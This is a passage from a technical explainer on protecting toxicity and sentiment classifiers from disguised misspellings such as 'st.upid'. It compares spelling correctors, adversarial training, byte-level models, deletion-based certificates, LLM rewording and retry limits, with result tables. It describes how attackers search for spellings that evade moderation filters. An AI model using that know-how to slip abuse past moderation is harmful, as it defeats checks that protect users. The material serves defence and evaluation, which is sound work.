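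| Protection | Words misread | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, one edit | Accuracy, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on adversarial examples | – | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline, a free spelling checker | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, larger vocabulary as backup | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
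| Recogniser, neutral word | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The neutral-word version misread more words than the version with a backup, yet it protected the classifier at least as well. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to its lower sensitivity, which they define as the number of different outputs an attacker can produce divided by the number of misspellings tried. If 100 misspellings of a word lead to only 11 different outputs, the sensitivity is 11%, and the attacker has 11 chances to fool the classifier instead of 100. For models like BERT, sensitivity was 30.3% when unknown words were left unchanged, 14.7% with the larger-vocabulary backup and 11.3% with the neutral word.

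Replacing unknown words with a neutral word loses information. In a second task, judging whether two sentences mean the same, this lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84%, partly because it replaced correctly spelt names. Leaving unknown words unchanged did not lower that accuracy, and accuracy under a one-edit attack was still 84.5%, compared with 60% for BERT alone. A site whose comments are full of names should probably leave unknown words unchanged.

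The recogniser also has weaknesses. Kurita and colleagues point out that it represents "there" and "three" identically, because they have the same first letter, last letter and inner letters, and that it can't handle look-alike characters. A site would still need the earlier steps.

### Language models as correctors

Large language models can read text that a conventional corrector cannot fix. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, shuffled the letters of nearly every word and, in another test, inserted several times as many invisible characters as visible ones. Many models still performed well. A site that already uses such a model for moderation may therefore gain little from a separate corrector, but a site that uses a small classifier could have a language model restore the text first.

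Restoring most of the corrupted words may not be enough. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a program that looked for corrupted words, partly by using a small language model to measure how improbable each word was, and replaced them with similar dictionary words. It restored 67% of the corrupted words, but between 22% and 25% of the words it flagged seem to have been correct already. Answers to the repaired questions were not significantly better in any of eight combinations of model and task, and were significantly worse in one. With only 100 questions per combination, the test could have missed a modest improvement. In moderation, the outcome would depend mostly on whether the program restored the insult.

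A language model can also rewrite too freely, for example by making an insult more polite. The site can limit this by measuring the edit distance between each original word and its replacement and rejecting large changes. *ContiGuard* avoids the problem by giving the classifier both the altered text and a language model's suggestion of what it might mean.

No known test has measured how much a language-model corrector improves a commercial toxicity or sentiment service.

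### What correction does to ordinary writing

A corrector treats any word missing from its dictionary as a mistake. It may change a surname into a common noun, or the Scots "a braw film" (a fine film) into "a raw film". Slang and short comments in other languages are also at risk. The Italian "bello" (beautiful), for example, is one letter away from "bellow". Some changes create insults, as when "dum biryani" becomes "dumb biryani", so people whose names, food or dialect are missing from the dictionary are likely to get a disproportionate share of false alarms.

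A simple spelling corrector may remove a negation from a review when it corrects a short word. For example, it may change "nto good" to "to good" because "nto" is one edit from "to" (a deletion) but two edits from "not". A corrector for reviews should count a swap of two adjacent letters as one edit and use the surrounding words to choose between candidates.

A site can prevent many of these errors by detecting the language first and adding words from its own archive, such as product names and local expressions, to the dictionary. A person should check the additions, because the archive's frequent words will also include popular disguised insults. A corrector that checks only spelling will miss real words used as disguises, such as "duck".

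The first six steps add very little delay. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of machine-written text, uses a similar series of character-level steps and reports negligible overhead. It also reports that only the texts to be classified should be cleaned, because cleaning the training texts removed altered examples that the model could learn from. A neural corrector takes longer, and calling a language model over the internet may take longer than the classification itself.

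### Scoring the text twice

Because cleaning can reveal an insult or create one, the safest approach is to score both the original and the cleaned text, then combine the results. The second query is necessary only when cleaning changes the text, so if it changes 1,000 of 10,000 comments, the number of queries rises by 10%. The site can send the original immediately and clean the text while it waits for the score.

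For toxicity, the site should normally score both the text as posted and the cleaned text, and use the higher score. In the 2017 test of Perspective, one phrase scored 86% with "stupid" and 2% with "st.upid". If cleaning restores the original spelling, the higher score is 86%, which is above Talk's default threshold of 80%. The average is 44%, so averaging would let the insult through.

Averaging works better when two classifiers have different weaknesses. Kurita and colleagues averaged the scores of a BERT model and a model built to recover altered words from their context. On altered Wikipedia comments, each model alone detected about 60% of the toxic ones, and the averaged score detected 73%. But F1 didn't improve, so false alarms must have increased too.

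Using the higher score also causes more false alarms, because a harmless comment now has two chances to cross the threshold. Suppose a service wrongly flags 500 of 10,000 harmless comments, and cleaning pushes another 60 over the threshold. The site can raise the threshold until the combined rule flags 500 again, then check whether it still catches more disguised insults than the service did without cleaning. If it doesn't, one of the cleaning steps is probably too aggressive, and switching the steps off one at a time can show which.

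A large rise in a comment's score after cleaning, such as from 2% to 86%, means that the comment either contains a disguised insult or was cleaned incorrectly. A moderator who sees the original text can usually tell which quickly, so the site should send these comments to a person instead of rejecting them automatically.

Using the higher score does not help with sentiment, because errors in both directions matter. If the original and cleaned versions get the same label, the shop can accept it. If the labels differ, the cleaned version's label is more likely to be right when cleaning changed only look-alike characters, invisible characters or an obvious typo. When the corrector has changed a negation or replaced an unrecognized word, the shop should leave the review out of its automatic totals until someone has read it.

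## Making the classifier and its deployment more resistant

Besides cleaning the text, a vendor, or a customer who trains their own model, can make the classifier itself better at reading altered text. Customers of a finished service can't retrain it, but they decide what writers learn about their scores, how often writers can resubmit, and which comments a person reviews.

### Adversarial training

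The simplest way to improve a classifier is to train it on altered texts that keep their original labels. Li and colleagues added 2,000 texts made by TextBugger to each of their training sets, which held between 10,662 and 25,000 ordinary texts. The table gives the share of altered texts that each model misclassified before and after this training.

| Texts | Logistic regression | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
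| Long film reviews | 95.2% → 28.0% | 90.5% → 15.7% | 86.7% → 11.6% |
| Short film reviews | 92.7% → 23.6% | 85.1% → 16.6% | 80.2% → 16.5% |
| Wikipedia comments (toxicity) | 92.3% → 27.6% | 82.5% → 15.4% | 94.8% → 11.0% |

Accuracy on unaltered texts changed much less. It rose by up to 2.6 percentage points for some models and fell by up to 4.1 for others.

Wang and colleagues got a larger improvement from fewer examples. They trained a BERT model on about 15,000 tweets, used MTTM to find altered messages that fooled it, and added 300 of these to the training data. Before retraining, the model missed between 12.0% and 81.4% of the altered messages, depending on the kind of change. Afterwards it missed between 0% and 5.9%. For swapped letters, the miss rate fell from 45.6% to 3.0%. Accuracy on ordinary tweets fell slightly, from 91.5% to 91.2%.

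Both tests probably overstate the protection, because they used the same kinds of change for training and testing. MTTM also alters words from a fixed list of 20, so the retrained BERT model may have needed to learn only a limited set of misspellings. All 300 added messages were toxic, so the model could have learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of abuse. The accuracy figure comes from unaltered tweets, so it wouldn't reveal that mistake.

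A real attacker would also keep searching for successful attacks after the retraining. Li and colleagues seem to have measured their "after" figures on texts that TextBugger had not adapted to the retrained models. When Pruthi and colleagues had their attack search for misspellings that fooled the retrained model, adversarial training hardly helped BERT. Similarly, in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that adversarial training reduced DeepWordBug's success rate only from 56.9% to 50.6% against a BERT model that detects rumours on Twitter.

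### Kinds of change missing from the training data

Kang and colleagues measured how far training on one kind of change helps with others. They trained a separate BERT model on each kind, using 2,584 texts, and tested each model on every kind. Half the test texts were harmless, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the accuracy for the spelling changes.

| Trained on | Inserted symbols | Repeated letters | Swapped letters | Missing letters | Look-alikes | Masking |
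|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted symbols | 81% | 74% | 61% | 62% | 72% | 78% |
| Repeated letters | 50% | 84% | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Swapped letters | 52% | 51% | 86% | 80% | 53% | 63% |
| Missing letters | 80% | 60% | 81% | 85% | 72% | 80% |
| Look-alikes | 54% | 68% | 64% | 67% | 81% | 57% |
| Masking | 74% | 76% | 73% | 71% | 74% | 84% |
| All nine kinds in the study | 85% | 84% | 86% | 87% | 82% | 85% |

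The models trained on a single kind of attack averaged 83% on that kind and 65% on the others in the table. Training on missing letters generalized best. Training on repeated letters didn't generalize, and scores of exactly 50.00% on inserted symbols, look-alikes and masking suggest that this model gave every text the same label.

Training on all nine kinds of alteration worked best in every column, so variety did not hurt performance here. That model averaged 86% over the nine kinds. Perspective, which had no such training, averaged 65%, down from 87% on the same texts before alteration. The comparison is unfair to Perspective because Kang and colleagues kept only altered texts that had already fooled a detector.

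Training a classifier on each new disguise as it appears can make it worse at handling earlier ones. When Kang and colleagues trained BERT on nine kinds of disguise one after another, it ended up scoring 92% on the last kind but 54% on the first, inserted symbols. They raised the average from 66% to 83% by keeping some of the old texts and penalising changes in the model's internal representation of them. Retraining on everything at once still did better, and with only about 23,000 training texts it would take little compute.

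### Training on spellings that people use

Le and colleagues tested adversarial training under harder conditions. They trained BERT on respellings from 34 million news comments, which were separate from the collection used to build ANTHRO's attack, and then used the attack to search for spellings that fooled the retrained model. They also built a model that converts every word to a code for its sound before classifying the text. The next table compares both models with the three cleaners from the previous section.

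| Defence | ANTHRO, toxic comments | ANTHRO, cyberbullying | ANTHRO and TextBugger, toxic comments | ANTHRO and TextBugger, cyberbullying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 71% | 82% | 88% |
| Three cleaners | 65% | 60% | 85% | 84% |
| Adversarial training | 41% | 35% | 72% | 67% |
| Sound-based model | 14% | 15% | 86% | 92% |

Adversarial training roughly halved the success of the human-written spellings, a much larger effect than cleaning had. But when the attack could also use TextBugger's edits, it still fooled the retrained model about 70% of the time. The sound-based model gives "stupid" and "stoopid" the same code, so it resists respellings that sound the same very well, but a typo that changes the code defeats it.

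The 11–28% from the TextBugger test is therefore a poor estimate of what a determined attacker would achieve. A developer can get a better estimate by leaving at least one kind of change out of the training data and running a new search on the finished model. The training set should also include harmless comments with the same odd spellings, or the classifier may flag comments just for containing words like "sooo".

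### Jigsaw's byte-level model

Retraining can't restore information that a tokenizer has discarded. Jigsaw avoided this problem in the model it described in 2022, which has no fixed list of words or word pieces. Lees and colleagues based it on Charformer, a design that learns how to group bytes. It works roughly like this:

1. The model looks up a vector for each byte and mixes in information from the neighbouring bytes.
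2. It divides the text into blocks of one byte, then into blocks of two, three and four, and combines the vectors in each block into one.
3. At each position, it scores the four blocks that contain that byte. For the "u" in "stupid", these are "u", "up", "stu" and "stup".
4. It turns the four scores into weights that add up to 1, then adds the block vectors together in those proportions.
5. It averages neighbouring results in pairs, which halves the length of the input for the rest of the model.

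A formula called softmax makes each weight proportional to *e* raised to the power of the block's score. If the four blocks scored 0, 1, 2 and 0, their weights would be about 8%, 22%, 61% and 8%, so the result would depend mostly on "stu". Training adjusts the scoring rule along with the rest of the model, so a misspelling can't fall outside the vocabulary.

To test the model, Lees and colleagues replaced letters at random in the Civil Comments archive. An "a" could become "4", "@" or "/\", and a vowel could become an asterisk or disappear. They tried replacement rates from 0% to 50% in ten-point steps. At 30%, only about 12% of six-letter words stay intact.

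AUC measures how well each model separated toxic comments from harmless ones, here on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With no letters replaced, the byte-level model, the older Perspective and two word-piece models performed about equally. All four got worse as the replacement rate rose, but the byte-level model scored highest at every rate above zero. After training on comments with 30% of letters replaced, it recovered fully, to 86.0. One of the word-piece models, a small version of Google's mT5, recovered to 84.5, 2.1 points below its score on unaltered text.

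The byte-level design helped, but the gap after retraining was only 1.5 points. The recovery has the same weakness as the other training results, because it depended on training with the kind of change used in the test. Nobody searched for the most damaging replacements. On ordinary English comments, the new model had an AUC of 97.7, slightly below the 98.2 of a BERT model that Jigsaw had built for the purpose.

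Jigsaw deployed a larger version of the model on 9 December 2021 for ten new languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Czech. English and the other existing languages kept their older models. Lees and colleagues planned to move these to the new design over time but gave no date. A test from around 2022 of how Perspective handles English misspellings may therefore have measured the older model.

### Guarantees against a limited number of edits

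Adversarial training can fail against an attack that nobody has tried. Certificates avoid this problem by covering every possible edit up to a limit, but the ones described earlier work only for small character-based models. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced a method that can also work with larger models by randomly deleting parts of the text.

The program makes many copies of a comment, deletes most of the characters from each, and classifies what remains. The label with the most votes wins. Suppose an attacker changes *r* characters, and the program deletes each character with probability *p*. With probability *pʳ*, a copy loses all the changed characters, and the original comment could have produced the same copy. The attacker can therefore influence only the other copies. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states the result as a bound on each label's share of the vote:

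original share − (1 − *pʳ*) ≤ share after *r* edits ≤ original share + (1 − *pʳ*)

In the worst case, the winning label loses 1 − *pʳ* and the runner-up gains the same amount, so the predicted label cannot change if the winner's lead is greater than 2(1 − *pʳ*).

Suppose the program deletes 90% of the characters from each copy and "toxic" wins the vote by 95% to 5%, a lead of 90 points. Five edits can reduce the lead by at most 82 points, so they can't change the label. Six could reduce it by 94 points, so the certified radius is five. Even a unanimous vote would give a radius of only six at this deletion rate. Deleting more text allows a larger radius but makes the copies harder to classify.

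The same mathematics works if the program deletes whole words, and most published results for text count edits in words. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to RoBERTa. In the table, the median radius is the number of word edits the certificate covers for a typical text.

| Task | Average words | Accuracy without deletion | Accuracy with deletion | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
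| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews (sentiment) | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

Accuracy fell most on film reviews, by about five points for a guarantee against changes to two words. The researchers suggest that this is because a single word such as "not" can decide the sentiment. The guarantee covers every two-word edit, including those that reverse the meaning, so a certified review may keep its label when it should change.

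Counting edits in words helps the defender against misspellings, because any number of changed letters in one word counts as a single edit. Splitting a word counts as two, since it changes one word and adds another. But a radius of two is small for a long review. TextBugger changed about 12 words in the average long review to fool Microsoft's service in 2018.

Short comments are harder to protect. If the program deletes 90% of the words, a 20-word comment has two left on average, and a nine-word comment loses all of them in 39% of copies. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore deletes a smaller share of short texts than of long ones. It reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered text. In the CERT-ED results, each extra word in the radius adds six or seven orders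 of magnitude, so an increase of 30 would extend the radius by only four or five words.

The CERT-ED experiments used 1,000 copies of a text to classify it and 4,000 to calculate its certificate. A customer could in principle do this with a commercial service, but OpenAI's lowest tier allows 5,000 queries a day, enough to classify five comments. The service would also not have been trained on copies like these, which have most of their words missing. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes "proxy" certificates that need less computation but have a measured risk of wrongly approving an input.

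The earlier certificates for small models need no random copies. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that developers obtain them by rescaling each layer, which limits how much one character edit can change the output. But these certificates covered very few reviews in the two-edit test. For now, certificates look more useful for long texts such as spam emails than for a comment section.

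### Rewording the comment and combining classifiers

Chai and colleagues use a language model to remove disguised spellings from comments. Their system prompts Meta's Llama to write several new versions of a comment with the same meaning. If Llama interprets "st.upid" correctly, its versions will contain "stupid" or another insult with normal spelling. Five classifiers then score the original and every new version, and the system combines the scores. Chai and colleagues chose Llama because many other advanced models refuse to work with harmful text.

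On the rumour tweets, DeepWordBug fooled an unprotected BERT model 56.9% of the time. Adding the reworded versions reduced the rate to 16.0%, and using five classifiers instead of one reduced it to 12.1%. The complete system also uses adversarial training and gives less weight to highly variable predictions. An attack left out of its training fooled the system 13.2% of the time, but that attack can change more than spelling.

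Much of the protection came from using several classifiers. The unfamiliar attack succeeded 30.7% of the time against BERT alone, but 14.8% of the time against all five classifiers combined with simple fixed weights. A developer could therefore probably skip the complicated weighting and lose little.

Chai and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect more versions to help. If a typical score has variance *v* and its average is a distance *d* from the threshold, then with *n* versions:

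probability of a correct label ≥ 1 − *v* ÷ (*n* × *d*²)

With *v* = 0.04 and *d* = 0.2, five versions guarantee at least 80% and ten guarantee 90%. However, these guarantees assume that the errors in the scores are unrelated. If Llama fails to recognise a disguised insult, all its versions may leave the insult out, and writing more of them won't help.

The system also needs a lot of computation. It runs five classifiers on ten versions of each comment, for a total of 50 classifications, and also calls Llama. A site with enough computing power for this should first check whether asking a language model if the comment is abusive works just as well.

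### Limiting what writers can learn

A site can make it harder to search for a working misspelling without changing the classifier. Talk's default warning to writers does the opposite.

Rounding scores gives only modest protection. In the earlier example, deleting "terrible" lowered a review's score from 0.96 to 0.78, and deleting "dull" or "plot" had less effect. If the service rounded scores to the nearest quarter, the full review would score 1, as would the versions without "dull" or "plot". But the version without "terrible" would score 0.75, so the tester would still find the most important word. Showing only "accepted" or "held" hides more, though a patient attacker can search with labels alone.

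Customers also need exact scores to choose a threshold, compare vendors and notice unannounced updates. A site can therefore reasonably hide scores from people who post comments, but a vendor that hides them from customers and researchers makes its own faults harder to find. An attacker can often get around the secrecy by opening an account with the vendor or practising on a free model.

Telling a writer which word got a comment flagged is less risky than showing the exact score, which lets an attacker measure the effect of every new spelling. Naming the word also helps an honest writer correct the comment. Chai and colleagues mention a conflict between robustness and transparency, and one of the attacks they test uses an explanation tool to find the words to alter. But someone who has called another person stupid can easily guess which word was flagged without such a tool.

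### Limiting repeated attempts

Limits on retries work best against people who test spellings on the site itself. If each new spelling has an independent 30% chance of getting through, someone who tries ten has a 97% chance of getting at least one through, while someone limited to three has a 66% chance.

A site can compare each new comment with those it has recently held from the same person. If only a few characters have changed and the toxicity score has fallen sharply, the site can hold the new version for a moderator. Replacing "stupid" with "st.upid" would trigger this rule. An honest correction to a very short comment might also trigger it, so the site shouldn't reject the new version automatically.

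The rule does little against someone who already knows a spelling that works, perhaps copied from another user. People can also spread their attempts over several accounts.

A vendor's query limits can obstruct outside testing, because a robustness test consists of many nearly identical texts. At 5,000 queries a day, a fifth of the queries in Hartmann and colleagues' audit of five services would have taken about 200 days. A vendor can avoid this by giving registered testers higher limits, exact scores and a fixed model version, while keeping stricter limits for everyone else. Testers should then report the classifier's performance both with and without the limits, so that a weak model doesn't look strong merely because it is hard to query.

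### Human review

Moderators can catch disguised insults that the classifier misses, but only if something flags those comments for them. Useful signs include a score that rises sharply after the text is cleaned, a close resemblance to a comment the site has already held, and a complaint from a reader.

Checking a random sample of low-scoring comments helps estimate how much abuse the classifier misses, but catches little of it. Suppose a site publishes 10,000 such comments a day, and 50 contain disguised insults. A moderator who checks 100 at random will find an insult about every two days. After 30 days, the moderator will have checked 3,000 comments and found about 15 insults, enough to estimate that between 0.3% and 0.8% of low-scoring comments are abusive.

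Human review delays the comments a site holds, exposes moderators to abuse, and depends on judgements that differ from person to person. Two people could independently judge the same sample of comments to measure how often they disagree.

Review by moderators can make a site easier to audit, unlike hidden scores and retry limits. If moderators record the original text, the score, their decision and the reason, an outside auditor can check whether the site treats similar comments alike. The site should remove names and other personal details before sharing these records. The site can also use the confirmed disguises, and the oddly spelt comments that moderators judged harmless, for adversarial training.
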